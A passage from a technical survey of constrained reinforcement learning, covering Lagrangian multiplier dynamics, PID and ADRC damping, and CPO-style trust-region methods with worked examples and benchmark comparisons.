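A solvable linear program of this kind has an optimum at a corner, where the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of constraints. Every visited state needs at least one nonzero variable because the policy must choose an action there. Without a cost limit, each visited state has exactly one, so the policy is deterministic. Each cost limit allows one extra nonzero variable. A plant with a thousand states and one cost limit therefore has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state,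 between two actions.

A finite CMDP can be written as a linear program in which the multiplier is the dual variable of the cost constraint, so the dual problem has the same optimal value as the original. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues extended this result to much larger problems in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), provided that some policy meets every limit with a margin. Standard duality theory does not give this result because the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses the fact that randomising between policies makes the set of achievable rewards and costs convex.

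A neural network can represent only some policies, so a duality gap may remain. Paternain and colleagues' bound on this gap shrinks as the network approximates arbitrary policies more closely, and grows with the multiplier and the planning horizon. In the scheduler example, if the network can only output a fixed setting, the best compliant policy always uses the slow setting and earns 4, while the dual value is 7, which leaves a gap of 3.

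Even with no duality gap, the resulting policy may violate the constraint. At the correct price of 6, every mixture of fast and slow has the same Lagrangian value, including always fast, which uses twice the budget. The theorem justifies solving the dual problem, but it assumes an exact maximum over policies at each price, and gradient training may stop at a poor local optimum.

### A price that never settles

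Suppose the scheduler finds the best policy for each price exactly. The price starts at $\lambda = 0.25$, and its updates use a step size of 1. Each fast policy exceeds the budget by 0.5, so the price rises by 0.5.

| Policy | Multiplier | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Fast | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Fast | 1 |
| 3 to 11 | 1.25 to 5.25 | Fast | 1 |
| 12 | 5.75 | Fast | 1 |
| 13 | 6.25 | Slow | 0 |
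| 14 | 5.75 | Fast | 1 |
| 15 | 6.25 | Slow | 0 |

The first twelve policies violate the budget, and then the multiplier alternates between 6.25 and 5.75 forever. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the swing in the multiplier to 0.05, but the setting would still switch completely between fast and slow, and the initial run of violations would last about 115 updates.

The average cost nevertheless approaches the budget. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero, adding up $N$ updates gives

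$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. After 100 updates, the scheduler's average cost is 0.56. Many convergence results for primal-dual methods likewise apply to the average over all the policies from training, not to any single policy.

To benefit from a guarantee that holds on average, the operator would have to save the policies and choose among them at random. Averaging the network weights would not work because a network's output is not linear in its weights. The last policy has a cost of either 1 or 0, and the best saved policy that complies always chooses slow, which earns 4 instead of 7. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the alternation by giving the policy the multiplier as an input and updating the multiplier during operation, so that switching produces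 the required mixture.

Results on last-iterate convergence concern the final policy from training. They usually rely on an added term that makes the best policy change smoothly with the price. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the scheduler's best policy chooses fast with probability $1/(1+e^{-(6-\lambda)})$. From the same starting point, its cost falls to 0.68 by the thirteenth policy and 0.53 by the twentieth, and continues towards 0.5 without oscillating. Ding, Wei and colleagues proved convergence of this kind in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), with regularisation on both the policy and the multiplier. The bonus does not prevent the early violations, however, and every policy on the way to 0.5 in the example is over budget.

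Regret bounds limit the total shortfall during learning, but they can hide violations. If the total counts $J_C(\pi_k) - d$, a cautious policy offsets an unsafe one, and the scheduler's total after 1,000 updates is only 6. A stricter total counts only the positive part, $\max(0, J_C(\pi_k) - d)$. The scheduler's stricter total is 253 after the same number of updates and keeps growing in proportion to them. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved that a regularised primal-dual method can keep the stricter total growing more slowly than the number of updates. The algorithm learns a model of the transitions, so the result does not cover the model-free methods described here. For a plant that learns in operation, only the stricter total is meaningful, because running a vessel cool later does not repair damage from overheating.

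### Damping the multiplier

Practical algorithms still oscillate, even though they improve the policy only partially between price changes. Stooke and colleagues analyse this oscillation by treating training as a system to control. The ordinary multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which makes it the integral term of a PID controller. When the cost returns to the budget, the sum is still large, so the price keeps pushing the cost down.

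Let $f = -J$, $g = J_C - d$ and let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters. For a binding constraint and very small steps, the combined updates behave like an oscillator:

$$\ddot{\theta} + A\,\dot{\theta} + \eta\, g\, \nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

The matrix $A$ provides the damping. For the scheduler at $\lambda = 6$, reward and penalty cancel for every mixture, so $A$ is zero and a small disturbance never dies out. A proportional term with strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\, \nabla g\, \nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$, which cannot reduce the damping because the added matrix is positive semidefinite.

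The full PID rule replaces the running sum with three terms. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ for the current excess,

$$I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\big).$$

The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ and the integral term $K_I I_k$ work as they do in the heater's PID controller, with the excess cost in place of the temperature gap. The derivative term responds to increases in cost, even those within budget, and ignores decreases so that it does not slow a recovery.

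For example, suppose the budget is 25, the gains are $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.1$, and the accumulated sum is 100. If the cost rises from 30 to 35, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.5, so the price is 2.6. If the cost then falls to 20, the terms are $-0.5$, 1.05 and 0, and the price drops to 0.55. With the integral term alone, the price would have fallen only from 1.1 to 1.05.

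Stooke and colleagues tested the rule with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots earn reward by reaching goals and incur cost by touching hazards. Raising the integral gain alone reduced the oscillations, but at high gains it also reduced the reward, because the multiplier swung between extremes in response to noise. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping the reward high. In all four environments where they varied the integral gain, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral gains. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in their example and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give an operator more time to intervene.

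Stooke and colleagues also addressed the scale of the rewards. If the scheduler's rewards were ten times larger, its critical multiplier would be 60, and with the same step size it would violate the budget for 120 updates instead of 12. Their method multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives the two gradients equal influence. When they rescaled one task's rewards by factors of 0.1 and 10, the learning curves remained nearly identical.

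### Whether PID gains carry over to other tasks

Later comparisons suggest that PID gains suited to one task can fail on another. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested PID on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. On a walking robot, it earned about as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian (3,190 against 3,134). On two navigation tasks, it kept the cost near the limit but earned only 6.2 and 6.4, against 27.7 and 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. The gains may have been too strong for navigation, in which case the method worked but needed retuning.

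In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the derivative gain directly, using PPO on CarPush, a task in which a simulated car pushes a box past hazards.

| Derivative gain | Share of training in violation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 35.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 46.8 |
| 0.01 | 67.3% | 34.7 |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 121.5 |

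The results vary, but the gain may not be the only cause. The average cost rises, falls and rises again as the gain shrinks, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs. A very small derivative gain should also behave much like proportional-integral control, which worked well for Stooke and colleagues. On a second task, the violation rate was above 99% with gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The test supports caution about reusing gains, but does not measure how sensitive the method is to them.

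### Four newer ways to set the price

Zhang and colleagues replace PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates all unmodelled influences on the cost as a single disturbance and compensates for it. Written out, their multiplier is still a weighted sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms, with two main changes. The algorithm recalculates one of the gains during training from how sharply the cost has been changing. It also measures the excess from a moving target, which starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to the budget. If the cost starts level at $J_0$, the target at time $t$ is

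$$d + (J_0 - d)(1 + c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}.$$

With a starting cost of 75, a budget of 25 and $c_r = 0.1$, the target is about 62 at $t = 10$ and 27 at $t = 50$. Lowering the target gradually avoids a sudden jump in the Lagrange multiplier, but it allows early violations by design, which is reasonable in a simulator and may be unacceptable on a plant.

On RacecarGoal, a navigation task with a simulated racing car, PPO policies violated the limit during 81% of training with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. The standard deviations were around 20 percentage points. In a separate test, removing either the moving target or the adaptive gain raised the violation rate from 33% to between 54% and 65%. Greater safety can reduce reward. With TRPO on a hopping robot, ADRC cut violations from 39% to 1%, but reward fell from 1,448 to 1,081.

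ADRC is also sensitive to its settings. On CarPush, raising one gain from 0.1 to 1 increased the violation rate from 16% to 86%, which is worse than PID. Some of the reported figures also need checking, because for three of the four base algorithms, the results listed under CarPush in one table appear under a different task in another. For two of those three, the PID and ordinary Lagrangian figures are also swapped.

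Yu and colleagues aim for a price that responds smoothly to the current policy. If an algorithm chose the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy, it would choose zero whenever the cost was below the budget and the maximum allowed value whenever it was above. Structural dual adaptation instead minimises

$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R - \lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,(d - \bar{c}) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta},$$

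where $R$ and $C$ are the discounted reward and cost of a run and $\bar{c}$ is the average cost. The first term gives more weight to runs with a high reward after the penalty, and $\tau$ controls how much more. The last term prevents the price from jumping. A simple numerical search finds the minimum, so the multiplier needs no step size.

If every run has the same cost $c$, then $\lambda = \beta(2c - d)$, or zero if that is negative. With a budget of $d = 25$ and the default $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 3.5 at a cost of 30. The penalty therefore starts once the cost exceeds half the budget, which builds in a safety margin.

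On two simulated robots, this reduced the share of training spent in violation from 39% with PPO-Lagrangian to 7%, and from 42% to 13%. The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update, so a steadier multiplier does not explain the improvement. The early start does not fully explain it either, because a variant with a fixed early penalty, which Yu and colleagues matched to begin at the same cost, still violated the limit in 25% of training on the first robot.

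On HASARD, a benchmark of first-person visual tasks, the method met the average budget in all 18 settings. PID exceeded the budget in nine of them, but never by more than 5%, so part of the difference comes from the method targeting a value below the limit instead of the limit itself.

The right value of $\beta$ still depends on the scale of the rewards. If each slot counts as a run, the default would keep the scheduler's multiplier at or below 0.15, far short of the 6 it needs, so the scheduler would always choose fast. Yu and colleagues prove that their method finds the exact optimum only if $\beta$ equals a value that depends on the optimal multiplier. That value is 12 for the scheduler, but the optimal multiplier is unknown before training.

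Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary correction during violations:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0, g)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $g$ is again the excess cost, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula is based on the shortest parameter change that would bring the policy's cost back to its limit. If the cost is roughly linear nearby, this change has length $g/\lVert \nabla g \rVert$. For an excess of 10, the length is 2 where the gradient has length 5, and 20 where it has length 0.5. A fixed proportional gain would raise the multiplier by the same amount in both cases, so it could overshoot where the gradient is large and recover slowly where it is small. The correction is zero once the policy complies, so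 it does not change the solution of the constrained problem, but it also cannot act before a violation.

CSPO earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, it earned 2,008, while PID earned 2,798 and also stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.85$ for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, so CSPO also needed some tuning by task. They also propose setting $\alpha$ from the size of the current violation, which would avoid having to choose a value for each type of task.

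A single multiplier also weights violations equally in every state, even when a limit must hold in each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They instead use a multiplier network, $\lambda_w(s)$, which outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

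Training such a network by ordinary gradient ascent makes the oscillations worse. A weight change that raises the penalty in one state also changes it in others that the network treats as similar. For example, training on a state where a reactor is near its temperature limit could also raise the penalty for a nearby state that is safe. As the policy moves away from a dangerous region, the network may also stop assigning the high penalty it had learned there.

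Zhang and colleagues first calculate what the price in each sampled state should be, then train the network to reproduce it, as in ordinary regression. The target is

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\, F(s)\big),$$

where $F(s)$ is positive if the policy will violate the limit at some point after starting from $s$, and $\rho$ is a penalty weight. With a current price of 2, $\rho = 0.5$ and $F(s) = 3$, the target is 3.5. A quadratic penalty in the policy's objective also responds to violations immediately, before the network has caught up. The choice of $F$ matters. If it counts discounted future violations, it is never negative and the target can only rise, whereas a function that is negative in safe states lets the price fall again. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence of the multipliers under standard assumptions, but a finite network trained on sampled states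 can still set the wrong price in states it has rarely seen.

### Several constraints that interact

With several limits, the usual approach gives each its own multiplier and adds the penalties together, which causes problems when the limits depend on the same behavior. Suppose the scheduler had two identical delay constraints, each with a multiplier that starts at 0.25. Both multipliers would rise by 0.5 after each fast policy, so their sum would rise by 1, doubling the effective step size. The sum would reach 6.5 after six updates, then alternate between 6.5 and 5.5. If instead reducing delay for one customer increases it for another, the two penalties can cancel and leave the policy unchanged even though both customers' limits are violated.

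*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) keeps the constraints separate when calculating each policy update. It searches for the parameter change that most improves the reward while staying within a trust region and satisfying a linear approximation of every constraint. It therefore solves for the multipliers afresh at each update, as does constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a rival to the Lagrangian approach.

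That calculation becomes unstable when two constraint gradients point in nearly the same direction. If the cosine of the angle between two unit gradients is 0.99, the matrix of their inner products has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. Inverting it multiplies errors along the weaker direction by 100. LOCU deals with this in three steps.

1. It leaves out any limit that no update within the trust region could reach, according to the linear approximation.
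2. It groups nearly parallel gradients and uses one from each group to define the search directions, while still enforcing every remaining limit.
3. It converts the reward gradient and the chosen constraint gradients into perpendicular directions with Löwdin orthogonalisation, which treats them symmetrically. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt method gives results that depend on the order of the constraints.

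If the policy is already over a limit, LOCU looks for a direction that reduces the violations without breaking the limits that the policy currently meets. Lim and Yoo tested it with narrow feasible regions and with strongly coupled constraints. They report that it met every limit in both cases, while its reward fell by around 21%. The other methods lost 26–49% with narrow feasible regions and 13–32% with strong coupling, and they frequently violated the limits. Some of them kept more reward than LOCU under strong coupling, but their violations mean that the rewards are not directly comparable.

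### When tuning outweighs simplicity

The ordinary Lagrangian method needs only an initial multiplier and a step size for each constraint, plus a cost critic. It is a sensible first choice for problems with one or two limits and a fast simulator. Trying every combination of three values for each of the three PID gains takes 27 training runs for one constraint. In the ADRC experiments, a PPO run of four million steps took about 10 hours on one graphics processor, so this search would take about 270 hours of computing.

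The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints. With three constraints and separate gains for each, the same grid has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations. An engineer would search more efficiently, or put the costs on a common scale and share the gains, but sharing is less reliable when the constraints interact. Lim and Yoo cite an earlier judgement that tuning multipliers for many constraints can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself". In such cases, the extra mathematics in a method such as LOCU may take less effort than the tuning it replaces.

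Tuning the gains on the real plant is rarely practical, because four million steps at one transition per minute would take more than seven years and every poor choice would cause real violations. The engineer has to choose them in simulation, where the reward scale, noise and delays may differ from those on the plant. A policy that stays fixed after training can be tested against its budget before use, but one that keeps learning on the plant also depends on whether the gains suit the real system.

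## Policy updates that keep the expected cost within budget

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) predicts the cost of each update before making it and looks for steps whose predicted cost is within budget, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty weight in response to measured costs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose method for training neural-network policies that nearly satisfies the constraints at every update. The accuracy of its predictions depends on the samples used to make them. Most of CPO's successors either reduce the computation needed for each step or change how updates are made near the cost limit.

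### Predicting the cost of a policy that has not run

The ideal update would pick the policy with the most reward among nearby policies within budget. To find it, the learner would need the cost of every candidate, but it has data only from the current policy, $\pi_k$. CPO therefore uses the prediction

$$\hat{J}_C(\pi) = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big],$$

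where $A_C$ is the cost advantage under $\pi_k$ and the states are those that $\pi_k$ visits, with discounting. If the candidate's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the predicted cost rises by 2. A matching formula predicts the reward.

The formula would be exact if the states came from the candidate policy, but they come from the current one. A reactor policy that runs hotter also spends more time in hot states, where the same action adds more cost, and the prediction leaves this out. The error vanishes for very small policy changes because, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the prediction and the true cost have the same value and gradient at the current policy.

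For larger changes, Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error:

$$J_C(\pi) \le \hat{J}_C(\pi) + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the visited states. The term $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average cost advantage in any state.

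An update that kept the whole right-hand side within budget would never break the limit, but its steps would be too small to be useful. CPO keeps only $\hat{J}_C(\pi)$ within budget and caps the divergence at a fixed size $\delta$, the trust region. The cost of the next policy can then exceed the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This worst-case bound explains why small steps help, but it is too loose for an operator to use as a safety margin. With the experimental settings of Achiam and colleagues, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. Even $\epsilon_C = 0.01$ would allow an excess of 56, while the budgets in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 with $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ would require a $\delta$ about 300,000 times smaller.

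### Computing the step

A network has thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem further. Let $u$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the reward, $b$ the gradient of the cost and $H$ the matrix that describes how the divergence curves around the current policy. CPO solves

$$\max_u\; g^{\top}u \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}u \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}Hu \le \delta.$$

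Reward and cost are now linear in the policy parameters, and the trust region is an ellipsoid. With a single parameter, the problem is easy to solve by hand. Suppose the reward slope is 1, the cost slope is 4, and the trust region limits steps to size 1.

| Current cost | Budget | Steps within budget | Step taken | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | Up to 1.25 | 1 | 24 |
| 20 | 22 | Up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 |
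| 30 | 25 | −1.25 or lower | −1 | 26 |
| 26 | 25 | −0.25 or lower | −0.25 | 25 |

In the first row the trust region stops the step, and in the second the budget does. In the third, no permitted step brings the cost down to 25, so CPO ignores the reward and makes the recovery step, which cuts the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$u = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1}b.$$

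With $H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this gives −1. From a cost of 26, the ordinary problem has a solution again.

With many parameters, CPO solves the dual problem, which has one unknown for each cost limit and one for the trust region, however large the network is. If $\lambda$ is the price of cost and $\mu$ the multiplier of the trust region, the step is

$$u = \frac{1}{\mu}\,H^{-1}\big(g - \lambda b\big).$$

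Suppose the example has a second parameter that raises the reward with slope 1 and does not affect the cost, so $g = (1,1)$ and $b = (4,0)$. If the cost is already at the budget, the solution is $\lambda = 0.25$, $\mu = 1$ and $u = (0,1)$. The term $\lambda b$ cancels the part of the reward gradient that would raise the cost, so the whole step goes into the second parameter. A multiplier method would have to reach $\lambda = 0.25$ gradually, whereas CPO recomputes $\lambda$ from each batch of data.

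Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large policy network, so CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ iteratively, without forming the inverse.

The predictions are curved, so a step that satisfies the limits under a straight-line approximation may still violate them. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled cost prediction and the sampled divergence are both within their limits. If the predicted cost in the first row were $20 + 4u + 2u^2$, the full step ($u = 1$) would give a cost of 26. Shortening the step to $u = 0.8$ would reduce the cost to about 24.5, which is within budget.

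### How estimation error weakens the guarantee

The worst-case bound assumes that CPO uses the exact current cost and advantages. Suppose the cost of a run has a standard deviation of 20 and CPO averages 100 runs. The standard error is 2, so the estimate may well be 22 when the true cost is 24. With a budget of 25, CPO would then allow a step of 0.75 in the example, and the true cost would rise to 27. The line search would not catch the error because it checks the step against the same estimate.

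Errors in the gradient estimate can also cause bad updates. In their higher-dimensional tasks, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO took unsafe steps because one setting of the advantage estimator made the estimated cost gradient far too large. In the one-parameter example, a policy with a cost of 26 needs a step of −0.25. If the slope were estimated as 8 instead of 4, CPO would move only half as far and stay over budget. Achiam and colleagues fixed the problem by giving less weight to long-range effects in the cost estimates.

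They also tightened the constraint by training a small network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and adding that probability to the cost. This made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO came close to the limit without it.

The experiments used simulated robots, from a point mass to a humanoid, which earned reward by running in a circle or collecting objects. CPO brought the cost to the limit and mostly kept it there. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but often went over or under it before then. On one task, its cost spiked when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier was still too small to restrain the new behavior. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations by the point mass but could greatly reduce its reward. In most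 of these comparisons, the plotted cost included the predicted-failure term, so the curves show how well CPO controlled a stricter quantity than the original cost.

Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 time steps of fresh data, which would take five to ten weeks to collect from a reactor with one-minute steps.

### Projection and first-order solutions

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), which Yang, Rosca, Narasimhan and Ramadge introduced in 2020, updates the policy in two steps. It first takes the best reward step within the trust region, ignoring the cost, and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the linearised cost limit. In the one-parameter example with a cost of 30, the reward step of 1 raises the predicted cost to 34, and the projection then lowers it to 25, making the total step −1.25. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but the total step in this example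 is outside the trust region, where the prediction is less reliable.

The split can also reduce the reward gained. In the two-parameter example, the reward step is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and projecting it gives $(0, 0.71)$, for a gain of 0.71. CPO's gain from the same position was 1 because its whole step was in the harmless parameter.

First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), also from 2020 and due to Zhang, Vuong and Ross, avoids the matrix $H$. It first works out the ideal action probabilities without asking whether the network can represent them:

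$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\Big).$$

If two actions start at probability 0.5, have combined advantages of 0.5 and −0.5, and $\mu = 1$, the better action's probability rises to 0.73. Ordinary gradient steps then fit the network to these target probabilities. The constrained update projection method (CUP), from 2022, first takes a step to increase the reward, then searches for a nearby policy with a lower predicted cost.

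Both need less computation per update than CPO, but they learn $\lambda$ by small gradient steps instead of solving for it, which brings back some of the lag that CPO removed.

### Barriers and penalties

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu proposed in 2020, adds a logarithmic barrier to the reward objective:

$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The barrier penalizes cost more steeply near the limit. Its slope has size $1/\big(t\,(d - J_C)\big)$. With sharpness $t = 20$ and a budget of 25, the slope is 0.01 at a cost of 20, 0.05 at 24 and 0.5 at 24.9. In the one-parameter example, the penalty balances the gain in reward when the slope reaches 0.25, so the policy settles at a cost of 24.8. Staying 0.2 below the limit loses 0.05 of reward. A sharpness of 200 would reduce the gap to 0.02, but the slope would change so suddenly near the limit that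 an ordinary gradient step could cross the limit.

IPO must start from a policy that is within budget. The barrier is infinite at a cost of 25 and the logarithm is undefined above that, so IPO has no direction in which to improve a policy with a cost of 30. An engineer could get a starting policy by first training only to reduce cost, or by imitating the existing controller. Noise can cause the same failure later, when a policy with a true cost of 24.5 produces a batch with an average cost of 25.5.

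Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), from 2022, works whether the current policy is within the limit or over it. It subtracts a weight $\kappa$ times the predicted excess, $\max(0, \hat{J}_C - d)$, from the objective and applies PPO's clipping to both reward and cost. The penalty is zero within budget, unlike a fixed penalty on every unit of cost, so any sufficiently large weight leads to the right solution. In the example, a weight above 0.25 is enough. But at $\kappa = 1$, the slope of the objective changes from +1 just inside the limit to −3 just outside it, and the policy can move back and forth across the limit.

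Incrementally penalised PPO (IP3O) smooths the switch. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced P3O's penalty with one that also rewards the policy for staying below the limit. For a predicted excess $x$, the penalty is

$$\kappa\,x \;\text{ if } x \ge 0, \qquad \kappa\,\alpha\,\big(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\big) \;\text{ if } x < 0.$$

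The incentive fades as the cost falls further, so it does little to make the policy extremely cautious. The size of $\alpha$ determines how early the incentive begins. With $\kappa = 20$, the value that Hazra and colleagues used, the policy in the example settles 0.44 below the limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, 2.2 below at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4.4 below at $\alpha = 1$. This lowers the reward by 0.11, 0.55 and 1.1, respectively.

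These losses contradict the paper's theorem that IP3O's penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one whenever $\kappa$ is at least the optimal multiplier. In the example the optimal multiplier is 0.25 and $\kappa$ is 20, yet with $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalised problem's solution has a cost of 22.8 instead of 25. The proof relies on an inequality that fails just inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the incentive restricts the achievable reward, and they include a term for it in a separate error bound.

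The paper compares IP3O with eight constrained methods on three sets of simulated robot tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two sets and slightly higher violations than the best method on the third, which used the smallest $\alpha$, 0.1. FOCOPS and PCPO got higher rewards on two running tasks but struggled to find a policy within the limit. On two running robots, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the trade-off between reward and violations is hard to judge. It also uses a different $\alpha$ for each set of tasks, so an engineer would have to tune it.

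### Switching between steps and reshaping the trust region

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan introduced in 2021, takes a step to raise the reward if the estimated cost is within budget, up to a small tolerance. Otherwise it takes a step to cut the cost. It uses no Lagrange multiplier or barrier. With steps of size 1 and no tolerance, the example's cost rises from 20 to 24 to 28, then alternates between 24 and 28. Steps of 0.1 would narrow the swing to between 24.8 and 25.2. The convergence guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from those that were within tolerance, so the last policy from training may exceed the budget.

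C-TRPO, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf proposed in 2024, reshapes the trust region so that it contains only policies within budget. It adds a barrier term to the divergence, which makes policies near the cost limit count as further away. With a logarithmic barrier of weight 1, the longest upward step in the example shrinks from 1 to about 0.7 at a cost of 20, and to about 0.17 at a cost of 24. These shorter steps leave more room for error in the estimates as the policy approaches the limit. Steps that reduce the cost can be longer. If the policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO uses a recovery step that ignores reward, as CPO does.

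### Cutting cost without abandoning reward

The recovery step does the most harm when the budget is zero, because any policy with some risk is over budget. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives a two-state example in which an agent can enter a second state, where one action is rewarding and safe and the other is risky. The best policy always enters and always chooses the safe action. But while the agent sometimes picks the risky action, entering adds cost, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of entering, it can never earn more than half the best reward.

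Safety-biased trust region policy optimisation (SB-TRPO) finds the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, requires a fraction $\beta$ of it, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives CPO, and Wagner and colleagues used $\beta = 0.75$. They proved that, for finite problems, the exact update with $\beta < 1$ reaches the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

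The practical version of SB-TRPO only mixes the best reward step with the best cost step, so it loses much of the freedom in choosing a step. In the two-parameter example with a cost of 30 and a budget of zero, CPO's recovery step $(-1, 0)$ cuts the cost by 4 and loses 1 of reward. SB-TRPO needs to cut the cost by only 3. The exact solution would lose 0.09 of reward, but the mixture loses 0.65.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated tasks. They set every cost limit to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. Three of the tasks show the range of results.

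| Method | Car Circle: reward | Cost | Point Goal: reward | Cost | Hopper: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 18 | 860 | 0.0003 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 880 | 0 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 3.9 | −2.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 0.00001 |
| PCPO | 12 | 4.4 | −1.6 | 18 | 750 | 3.9 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 88 | 970 | 0.09 |
| CUP | 9.6 | 48 | 7.2 | 110 | 1,400 | 0.43 |
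| P3O | 7.6 | 11 | 0.05 | 36 | 110 | 0.03 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO earned over a third less reward than PCPO, with about a sixteenth of the cost. On Point Goal, it earned a third of CUP's reward with a sixth of the cost. It earned more reward than CPO on the same task, but its cost was about twice as high, and only 68% of its episodes were free of violations, against 86% for CPO. On Hopper, a hopping robot with a speed limit, CPO did slightly better on both reward and cost, so its recovery step is not always a handicap.

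The direction of the updates supports the explanation. On Car Circle, CPO's steps were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, which suggests that it spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's steps were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees. Varying $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward for safety almost linearly, so an engineer can predict the effect of adjusting it. But SB-TRPO always pushes cost towards the lowest achievable level and does not accept an arbitrary positive budget, so it cannot implement a rule that tolerates overheating in 1% of minutes.

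### Removing the conflict between gradients

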